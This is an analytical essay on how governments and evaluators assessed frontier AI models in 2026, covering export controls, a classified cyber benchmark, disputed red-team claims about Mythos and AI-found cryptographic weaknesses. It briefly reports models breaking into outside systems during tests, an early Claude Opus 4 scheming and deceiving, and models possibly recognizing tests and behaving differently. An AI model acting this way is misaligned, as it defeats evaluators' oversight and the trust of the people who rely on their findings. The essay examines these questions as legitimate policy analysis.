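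In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, but Morse expected it to grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

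Even if the designation survives, it reveals little about how dangerous Claude is. Under the majority's reading, a company can be a supply chain risk for openly limiting what its product will do, but most people would take the label to mean that investigators had found something hostile. Lin's question about the remedy is more informative. The Pentagon had a real interest in not depending on a supplier that might refuse a military task, but it could have protected that interest by buying from someone else.

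### Was Anthropic singled out?

After the June export-control order, some observers suspected that officials were targeting Anthropic. Just Security noted that it wasn't clear why only this company's models had been treated this way. In April the White House had already removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company.

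Two weeks after the order, OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, so its case is the best available test of the suspicion.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued a binding order and threatened penalties | Made a request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before a full public launch |
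| Who could use the model afterward | Nobody, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality | Vetted partners |
| How the company responded | Did not agree to withdraw Fable 5, then obeyed the order | Agreed, though chief executive Sam Altman said the process wasn't "optimal" |

The request makes it unlikely that officials simply wanted to hurt Anthropic, because they asked its main rival to give up sales too, but it doesn't show that they treated the two companies equally. By late June officials had a reason to look consistent, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Anthropic may have received an order rather than a request because it refused to withdraw Fable 5, but we don't know whether officials would have used the same power against OpenAI.

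A fair comparison would also require knowing whether GPT-5.6 was as dangerous as Mythos 5, but the government has published no test that compares them. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently, and what legal authority officials had for requesting changes to a model while threatening export controls (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*). On the public evidence, officials probably worried about any model at this level, and hostility toward Anthropic may have made them quicker to use compulsion. The evidence for hostility is stronger at the Pentagon, where a court found retaliation, than at the Commerce Department.

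Officials gained influence over Anthropic whatever their motives. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares and had strong reasons to avoid another fight.

### National security as an argument against regulation

The same administration had spent the previous year arguing that AI needed fewer rules, also for the sake of national security. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that the threat is losing a race to a rival, usually China or the United States, and that safety rules make it harder to win. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That May the House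 of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. Officials who hold this view have a reason to dispute alarming findings, because these support new rules.

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation depends on three false assumptions: that a country can keep the lead it gains, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that a faster but less regulated industry makes the country safer. To dispute the first assumption, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. CAISI's estimates support the claim that leads last months rather than years. But they also show that the United States still led in 2026, and an eight-month lead is worth more when AI improves quickly.

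On the second assumption, Abiri relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, whose findings may not apply to AI. The third objection is the strongest, because weak safeguards on American models also help people who want to attack Americans. Abiri also says people keep making the argument because it serves companies and politicians. That may be true, but anyone can check the three assumptions without knowing those motives.

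Both uses of national security appear in the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI. The president praised his administration for removing constraints on developers but also set up a voluntary process for testing their models. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to examine a model before its wider release, while the final version allowed up to 30 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticizes the administration's "contradictory impulses" and its openness to outside interests.

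### What the institutes' new names changed

Both governments had already rewritten the remits of their testing institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The change narrowed the range of harms the institute covers, but it continued to test for dangerous capabilities and later did so on Mythos Preview.

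The United States followed in June 2025, when Lutnick turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later he signed the export-control order. CAISI became the industry's main contact in the government, with the job of comparing American AI with that of adversaries and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. Resisting regulation on companies' behalf is hard to reconcile with neutral measurement.

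Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center kept testing models, although observers had expected it to move from safety toward speeding up AI development. The new remit affected what the center looked for more than how it measured. A center that must track "adversary AI" will find more foreign threats than one told to study harms from any source, even if every test is sound.

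### How China has securitized AI

China's government has also presented AI as a security matter, for partly different reasons. Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that the central government did so to mobilize local officials, companies, scholars and the public behind its plans. The message was persuasive because of historical anxiety about falling behind in technology, the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power, and the rivalry with the United States.

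China's leaders didn't need a legislature's permission to act, so the audience they had to persuade was different from the usual one. They needed local governments to spend money and companies to follow national priorities. Zeng warned that describing AI as a matter of national security could undermine China's own goals in AI. It gives foreign governments more reason to restrict Chinese companies and refuse to cooperate with them.

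Later policy has both promoted AI and controlled it. In 2023 the National Security Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, called for better security governance of data and AI. Rules issued that summer required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and required those able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment. This fits the state-centered approach that *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* describes, but Abiri argues that competition has held back regulation in both China and the United States. The two accounts can both be right if the Chinese government is strictest about what threatens its political control and more lenient where rules might slow its companies down.

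Each government's claims also support the other's. American officials cite Chinese progress when they argue for faster development or tighter export controls, and Chinese officials can cite those controls as proof that China must become self-reliant. The sense of threat can grow without either side inventing anything, because each can point to what the other has said and done.

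## Can a classified finding be believed?

When a government acts on a secret test of an AI model, the public may learn only that the test took place and that officials found the result alarming. Outsiders then have to judge the finding by who vouches for it, and in 2026 many of those people stood to gain or lose from it. Some findings should still stay secret, at least for a while.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

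A full account of how a model broke into a network is also a set of instructions for the next attacker. Even a partial account can help attackers. If an agency announced that a model had found a flaw in a particular company's firewall, foreign hackers would know where to look, and they have capable models to search with.

Testers may also need classified knowledge to design a good test. How much a model adds to attackers' abilities depends on what they can already do. Intelligence agencies know far more than university researchers about what foreign intelligence services can do, and they know the layout of military networks. Developers also can't train their models on classified tasks, just as they can't train them on CAISI's private tests.

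Outsiders can't check the work behind a classified finding. They can't see whether the tasks resembled real attacks or whether anyone was defending the network. Without the baseline, they can't tell whether a skilled person or a cheaper model would have done as well. They also can't look for errors, which do happen. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during tests. Readers know that Mythos Preview's Firefox score rested on two flaws only because Anthropic published that detail.

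Officials with clearances can look for such problems in a classified test, but there are fewer of them, and some work for the agency that ran the test.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA's director) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA's director) build and maintain it, in consultation with White House offices and NIST, the civilian standards agency.

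The benchmark needs a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director determines this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Because that release comes before the public one, the public may wait longer than some news reports imply when they describe this as a review before public release.

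The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Developers can decline all of this, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that thought the benchmark had misjudged its model couldn't sue under the order. The benchmark assesses only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not make a model count as covered.

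Stanciuc reported that in early August a White House official said the framework was complete and officials were discussing the next steps. By then the public knew that the tests measured offensive ability and that taking part was voluntary, but the tasks and the threshold were classified. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described the companies and the White House as working on "secret safety measures" and reported that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

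The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the secrecy also affects developers, who may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American signals-intelligence agency. But the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn more than the public does.

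### The proposal for independent assessors

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' policy paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No technically qualified outsider can catch a mistake.

The order is less clear than this suggests. It lets the director decide the threshold, but for individual models it says only that developers may engage "the Federal Government". Several departments also help write the benchmark. Still, Ropes & Gray reads the order as the Federation does, and the order names no other official for the job. An outside check would be useful even if several agencies shared the decision, because they would all rely on the same secret test.

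The NSA also has its own reason to set the threshold low. Designating a model as covered opens the way to early government access, and the agency has an interest in examining new models because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have the secure facilities and technical staff that evaluation requires, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. No such criteria were public when the Federation wrote.

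The Federation of American Scientists concedes that an extra layer takes time and money but thinks this is manageable, because the contracts and buildings already exist. Time may be the harder problem, since thirty days is not long to test a frontier model and every day the assessors use leaves the agencies one fewer. A developer that expected delays could also choose not to take part.

The centers would be independent of the developers but not of the government, whose contracts fund them. One that the Federation suggests, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has done secret mathematical research for the NSA for decades. Such assessors would probably be good at noticing a broken test environment or a missing baseline, but they seem less likely to contradict a conclusion that their sponsor had already announced. And unless they could publish something of their own, their assessment would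 be secret too.

### What did Mythos do to classified systems?

On June 11, the day before the export-control order, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. Listeners had good reason to believe the claim because Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

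But this was an open session of a different committee, and no witness was there to speak for the NSA. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from a trade association and three from research groups. Three days before the session, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that no administration officials would testify.

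Warner had made a similar claim in the spring, but it was weaker than the June one because it described what the model could do, not what it had done. Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* quotes him on the tool's ability to "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems".

*The Economist* reported the quotation on June 14. About a week later it spread on social media, where people claimed that the model had "hacked the NSA". On June 21 the article's author called that claim false, according to Tom's Hardware. The test was an authorized exercise by a red team, which attacks its own organization's systems to find weaknesses.

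Two days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a fuller account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, though this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

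Finding some vulnerabilities is far less than breaking into almost everything. The official's version is more credible than Warner's because it is more specific and fits the journalist's correction, though that version and the correction could share a source. But the official is anonymous and belongs to a government that would rather people not think its classified networks are easy to enter. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web (2026) observed that the dispute was over how to interpret a red-team result, not over the model's underlying capability. The interpretation depends on details that neither Warner nor the official gave.

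| Missing detail | An answer that would make the result alarming | An answer that would make it fairly ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | The model began outside the networks | Testers gave it an account inside |
| Source code | It saw only what an outsider could see | Testers gave it the systems' code |
| Human help | It worked alone | Experts chose its targets and checked its ideas |
| Meaning of "broke into" | It took control of systems | It listed flaws that might be exploitable |
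| Baseline | The same team had needed weeks without it | Nobody had made the comparison |

Access to the network probably matters most. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so getting in is a large part of an attacker's problem. A test that starts inside shows what a spy or someone who had already broken in could do with the model, but it shows little about what an outsider could do. Access to source code matters for a similar reason, because most attackers don't have the code of classified systems, although a foreign intelligence service might have stolen some of it.

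Human help is harder to assess. Tom's Hardware reports that the testers paired Mythos with other tools, a detail the official didn't mention to the Associated Press. If skilled testers used the model as one tool among several, the result reflects their skill and the other tools as well as the model. It may still be important, since a foreign intelligence service would also use skilled people.

A red team's success isn't news without a baseline. Martelle's *Eligible Receiver 97* describes a 1997 exercise in which NSA testers with off-the-shelf equipment penetrated Defense Department networks and seriously degraded military command systems. The speed would be new in 2026. Finishing in six hours would be a dramatic change if the same team had needed three weeks on the same networks without Mythos, but if it had needed two days, the model would be a useful tool.

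The answers also support different policies. A model that can break in from outside on its own is a reason to restrict access to it and perhaps to disconnect some systems. A model that finds flaws when insiders give it the code is mainly a reason to let defenders use it.

The exercise may have influenced officials more than Warner's remark influenced people outside the government. If the NSA had seen what Mythos could do to classified networks, that would help explain why the agency reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. This is a guess, and outsiders can't test it while the details of the exercise stay secret.

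### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning "quite rare".

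The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms, so readers couldn't tell whether the warning was about the theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Experts told Geller there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, they wrote that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect the post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies too named no algorithm. They withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates, and didn't say whether both had found the same weakness.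 They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the three agencies' statement. Both can be true, but readers had to work out for themselves how. For example, a weakness that only a wealthy state could exploit would threaten military secrets without threatening most bank accounts. It would also matter more for secrets that must be kept for decades, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

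Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came closest to providing an outside check. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He also confirmed that it concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to the research Anthropic had just published. He saw no immediate threat and expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security". The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse referred reporters to the NSA for questions about who had made it and why the details were secret.

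A second state's confirmation is better evidence for a mathematical finding than it would be for the result of a red-team exercise. Mathematicians who receive the argument can check it themselves, without the model or the company's computers. British officials would have had to watch or repeat the test to check what Mythos did to a classified network. But Whitehouse did not say how the NCSC had established that the discovery was valid, and the strength of its confirmation depends heavily on the method it used.

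Suppose, using invented figures, that after the American announcement an outsider thinks the weakness is equally likely to be real or a mistake. Suppose also that a British team that does its own mathematics would confirm 95% of real weaknesses and 5% of mistaken ones. Its confirmation would raise the chance that the weakness is real from 50% to 95%. If there is an even chance that the British are only repeating what the Americans told them, the confirmation would raise it to only 65%. An outsider can't know which case applies without some account of what the British did.

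British and American intelligence agencies work closely together, so they may share assumptions and mistakes, as they did over Iraq's weapons. The news was also useful to the NCSC, which wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any suggestion that the NCSC's deadlines were optional, and the NCSC likewise presented the American advisory as a sign of how important its timelines were.

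The parties' actions are also evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. The NCSC didn't change its timetable, which suggests that it didn't consider the danger urgent for most organizations. Britain's confirmation is therefore a reasonable ground for believing that the warning has a real basis. But a hospital can't work out from that confirmation which of its systems to replace first, as it could if the affected algorithms were published.

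Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the silence does harm of its own, because major computer upgrades are expensive when carried out in a panic. Holders of bitcoin, whose transactions rely on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves, could not learn from the joint statement whether their money was at risk. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak for the government. The NSA's codebreakers can exploit weaknesses that the public doesn't know about, so its silence is harder to interpret than NIST's would be.

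The finding may already have led the NSA to restrict research. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the agency had forced the companies to stop AI cryptography research and had proposed rules for future work. The day before, the companies had cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the report is right, cryptographers can't judge whether the shutdown was justified, because they don't know what the companies found.

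### Checking a finding without publishing it

An agency can keep its evidence secret and still let cleared outside reviewers examine it and publish their own conclusions, much as METR did with Anthropic's private risk report. The review is more credible if the agency doesn't choose all the reviewers and if they can disagree publicly. They should also list what they asked for and did not get, so that anyone can see how far the review went.

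Agencies can often publish the method and withhold the dangerous details. UK AISI reported the number of steps in its simulated attack, the number of attempts, the model's starting access and the absence of defenders, all without exposing a real network. The intelligence agencies could answer all five questions in the table about Mythos without disclosing any flaw. For the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, they could publish the number and type of tasks, how well human experts do on them and how often the test gives different results when repeated. The case for hiding the threshold is stronger, since a developer that knew it might aim to score just below.

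Cryptography is the hardest case for this approach because rivals who knew which algorithm was weak could set thousands of AI agents to look for the flaw. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser helped invent in the 1980s, offer a partial answer. They let one party convince another that it knows a secret without revealing it. Outsiders could encrypt a message with each of ten common algorithms, and the companies could in principle prove that they had the key to at least one, without showing which. This would work only if the companies could break an algorithm, since a weakness that makes an attack somewhat easier may not be enough to decrypt any of the messages.

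Delayed release lets outsiders check a finding once it can do less harm, but the delay can be long. Documents about the third phase of Eligible Receiver came out about two decades after the exercise. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with the NSA's involvement and kept quiet about how it had chosen part of the cipher. Critics suspected a back door. Around 1990 two academics published a powerful method of attack and found that the cipher resisted it unusually well. In 1994 an IBM designer confirmed that the company had known of the method since 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it. The critics were right, however, that the cipher's keys were too short, and the NSA had favored the shorter length.

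Findings about frontier models would be nearly useless for judging a policy if they were released after a 20-year delay. Officials could instead commit in advance to publishing them after a set date or event, such as the repair of a flaw, unless an independent reviewer agrees to an extension.

Officials can also write down a prediction, seal it, and open it later. To seal it, they publish a cryptographic hash of the document, as Anthropic did for unrepaired vulnerabilities, or leave a copy with a court. A hash doesn't prevent someone from sealing many predictions and opening only the correct one. With three yes-or-no questions, eight sealed documents cover every possible set of answers. So officials would have to announce how many documents they had sealed and open all of them on a fixed date.

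Sealed predictions could test the classified benchmark itself. The NSA could use its secret scores to predict how a group of new models would rank in tests by UK AISI or another public evaluator, seal the prediction before the tests, and open it when the results were published. If the predictions were repeatedly right, outsiders would have reason to believe that the benchmark measures real ability without seeing its tasks, though they would still have to take the threshold on trust.

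## Does politicization reduce trust in evaluators?

People who can't check a finding have to rely on the reputation of whoever reports it. If evaluators seem to serve a party, a company or a security agency, some officials and voters may stop believing them even when they are right. Nobody appears to have measured whether this has happened to evaluators of AI models. The best available evidence, from research on a scientific journal, energy technologies and tornado warnings, suggests that some kinds of political involvement reduce trust far more than others.

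### Three meanings of credibility

Someone who says an evaluator has lost credibility may mean that its results have become less accurate, that other experts trust it less, or that the public and officials trust it less. Any of these can happen without the others.

An evaluator may keep its reputation for months while its results get worse, for example if new models learn to recognize tests and behave differently in them. Experts can also lose trust in an evaluator whose accuracy hasn't changed. When officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, its testers knew as much as before, but outside specialists had less of their work to check. Politicians and voters may trust an institute more or less for reasons unrelated to testing, such as a president praising it or dismissing its head. National averages can hide these changes. If trust rises by 20 points among Democrats and falls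 by 20 among an equal number of Republicans, the average stays the same.

Lower trust is sometimes justified, for example when officials have begun to alter an agency's results. Changes in trust do harm when they lead people to reject a sound finding or accept a bad one because of who is promoting it.

### Taking sides in an election

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of this affected trust in the journal. In an online experiment in the summer of 2021, Zhang showed a random half of 4,260 American adults a summary of the endorsement and the other half a message about the journal's new visual design. The table shows the effect of the endorsement message on the 3,885 who favored Biden or Trump. Effects are in standard deviations,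 a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Asks for a *Nature* article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

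A drop of 0.85 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the range to about the bottom fifth. The loss of trust also affected behavior. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, just as the Delta variant was spreading. In the comparison group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14 points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

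*Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate lowered Trump supporters' ratings of the journal's knowledge more than their ratings of its impartiality, although an endorsement has little to do with how much science the editors know. An evaluator that comes to look partisan therefore can't assume that people who doubt its motives will still respect its expertise.

The experiment shows what happens when researchers tell people about an endorsement, but most people never hear of one. Zhang questioned participants only once, so the effect may have faded within days. The message also reminded them that *Nature* is among the most prestigious journals in the world, while most voters have probably never heard of METR or CAISI.

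When AI evaluators take a political position at all, they usually recommend a policy, such as delaying a release. They don't endorse presidential candidates. Zhang contrasts the *Nature* result with an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. That experiment suggests an evaluator can recommend restricting a model without losing much trust.

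But people can come to associate an evaluator with a party even if it never takes a side. That could have happened to CAISI when the White House removed its head, or when legislators in both parties used its findings on Chinese models for their own arguments. Neither experiment tested what happens when politicians create the association. Zhang did find that the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely as among those who had been sure of it. If that holds for AI, an evaluator with a reputation for neutrality could lose more trust from its first partisan episode than from later ones.

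### Casting doubt on the science

The political scientists Toby Bolsen and James Druckman use "politicization" more narrowly, to mean emphasizing the uncertainty that all science involves in order to cast doubt on a scientific consensus. In nationally representative survey experiments published in 2015, they told Americans about new energy technologies that scientists supported, then showed some of them politicizing messages. The messages weakened the effect of the scientific consensus on people's support for the technologies. Warning people beforehand to dismiss such messages counteracted much of this effect. Corrections afterward also helped, but less reliably, and worked best when people had a reason to want an accurate answer.

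Bolsen and Druckman measured support for a technology, which can fall while trust in the scientists stays the same. Their remedy, telling the public in advance to ignore doubts about the science, also assumes there is a consensus to defend. There was no consensus on whether Mythos Preview was uniquely good at finding flaws, and people who stressed the uncertainty were right. The remedy would have misled the public in that case.

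Evaluators could still use the finding about timing by stating at the outset what a result doesn't show. Opponents then can't later claim that the evaluators hid the limitation. UK AISI did this when it reported that its simulated network had no defenders. Disclosure may help less when few readers notice it, as with Anthropic's footnote on the limits of its Firefox test.

### False alarms

Officials who worry about exaggerated warnings often cite the story of the boy who cried wolf. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have been able to test whether people who hear many false alarms become less likely to believe later warnings.

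Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence of serious harm from false alarms. They compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004, accounting for other differences between tornadoes. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. But they measured only casualties, so they had to infer that people had stopped heeding the warnings.

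Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 residents by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), usually within weeks of one of 17 severe weather events. Only 11% of the households sampled took part. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. They also trusted local weather forecasters less, but the correlation was only −0.12, so differences in false alarms account for about 1.5% of the variation in trust.

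In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect on behavior in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to have done so. But the average participant lived in a county where almost 90% of warnings were false, and nearly a third lived where all of them were. If false alarms have most of their effect at much lower rates, a survey in this region could easily miss it.

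These studies also help explain why the cry-wolf effect is often weak. The calculation showing how a company devalues its warnings by exaggerating depends on listeners knowing how often the company is wrong. Without that knowledge, they can't discount its warnings accurately. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, where 1 meant "never", although more than half the warnings were false in most of these areas.

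The public will probably keep track of false alarms about AI even less accurately than false tornado warnings. Residents can see whether a tornado came, but if a developer withholds a model or officials restrict it, nobody learns what attackers would have done with it. An official who reads every report from the same few evaluators may remember which reports proved wrong. So if false alarms about AI damage trust, the damage may appear among officials and specialists well before it appears in opinion polls.

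The weather service also has advantages that AI evaluators lack. It doesn't profit from its warnings, it has issued them for decades, and neither political party gains much from a tornado. Over a third of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed defined a false alarm as a warning given without good reason, and some of them suspected lying. Such suspicion is likely to be more common when the warning comes from a company about to sell shares.

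Evaluators can also lose trust by failing to warn. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both kinds of error lowered trust in the National Weather Service, according to a summary by Lim and colleagues. For volcanoes, missed events may be worse than false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026) cites the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019, where the failure to warn brought lasting criticism. If the same is true of AI, evaluators who care about their reputation have a reason to err toward alarm, because people will remember if they cleared a model that was later used in an attack.

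Stating probabilities may make both errors less damaging. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people trusted warnings that gave the chance of a tornado more than warnings that only marked an area on a map. An evaluator who says there is a 30% chance that a model would help a novice break into a hospital network isn't shown to be wrong if nobody succeeds. But this also makes the claim harder to check, because it takes many such forecasts to tell whether events the evaluator gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

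### What Americans think about AI

Polls from 2026 show strong support for outside checks on AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* that a July survey found bipartisan support for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test.

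Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll that found little confidence in either party to manage AI, so an evaluator that appeared to work for either one would start at a disadvantage in earning public trust.

A September poll of 1,007 likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026), gives results by party.

| Share of likely voters who | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
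|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 37% | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Are unsure about Trump's handling of AI policy | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Care more about safety than innovation in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |

The parties differ by only seven points on whether safety matters more than innovation. They differ far more on the president's AI policy, though many Republicans were still undecided about it three months after the export-control order. Voters had apparently not yet settled into the usual party positions on AI, which leaves evaluators some room to avoid taking sides. The margin of error is four points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

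None of these questions measures trust in a particular evaluator. People can want independent standards and still distrust everyone who might apply them. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asks about the companies, but a low opinion of executives is little evidence of how people see METR or UK AISI. No published study appears to have measured whether treating AI findings as national-security matters changes how much people trust the evaluators, so claims that it has destroyed their credibility, or left it intact, are extrapolations from other fields.

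### Who pays, who grants access and who can stop publication

Without data on trust in evaluators, the next best evidence is whether they are independent enough to justify that trust. The table covers one auditor and four bodies that test frontier models.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can delay or block results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers provide free use of models | Developers | Developers, where the agreement lets them |
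| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial contracts | Developers, for unreleased models | Developers, for confidential material |
| UK AISI | The British government | Developers, for unreleased models | The government, and developers for confidential material |
| CAISI | The US government | Developers, for unreleased models | The Commerce Department and the White House |
| Government Accountability Office | Congress | Nobody, when it tests public chatbots | Legislators who request a report can delay it for up to 30 days |

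METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see unreleased models or internal documents. In 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review.

A veto can mislead readers even if developers rarely use it. Suppose an evaluator does ten reviews, three of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. Readers see eight reviews, one of them critical, and conclude that about 12% of reviews find problems, when the true figure is 30%. An evaluator could prevent this by announcing each review when it begins, because readers would then notice if one never appeared. Readers would find it harder to detect an evaluator softening its wording in the hope of getting access to the next model.

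Developers sometimes publish bad news about their own models. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive people, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Readers learned of this advice because Anthropic chose to include it in its own report on the finished model.

The government institutes don't need developers' money, but they need developers' cooperation to test a model before release, and they answer to ministers or cabinet secretaries. UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview dealt with an American company's product, so British ministers had little obvious stake in the result. CAISI is more exposed to pressure, because the officials who can pause its reports serve an administration that promotes American AI, and because its small budget makes it more dependent than UK AISI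 on help from developers and other agencies.

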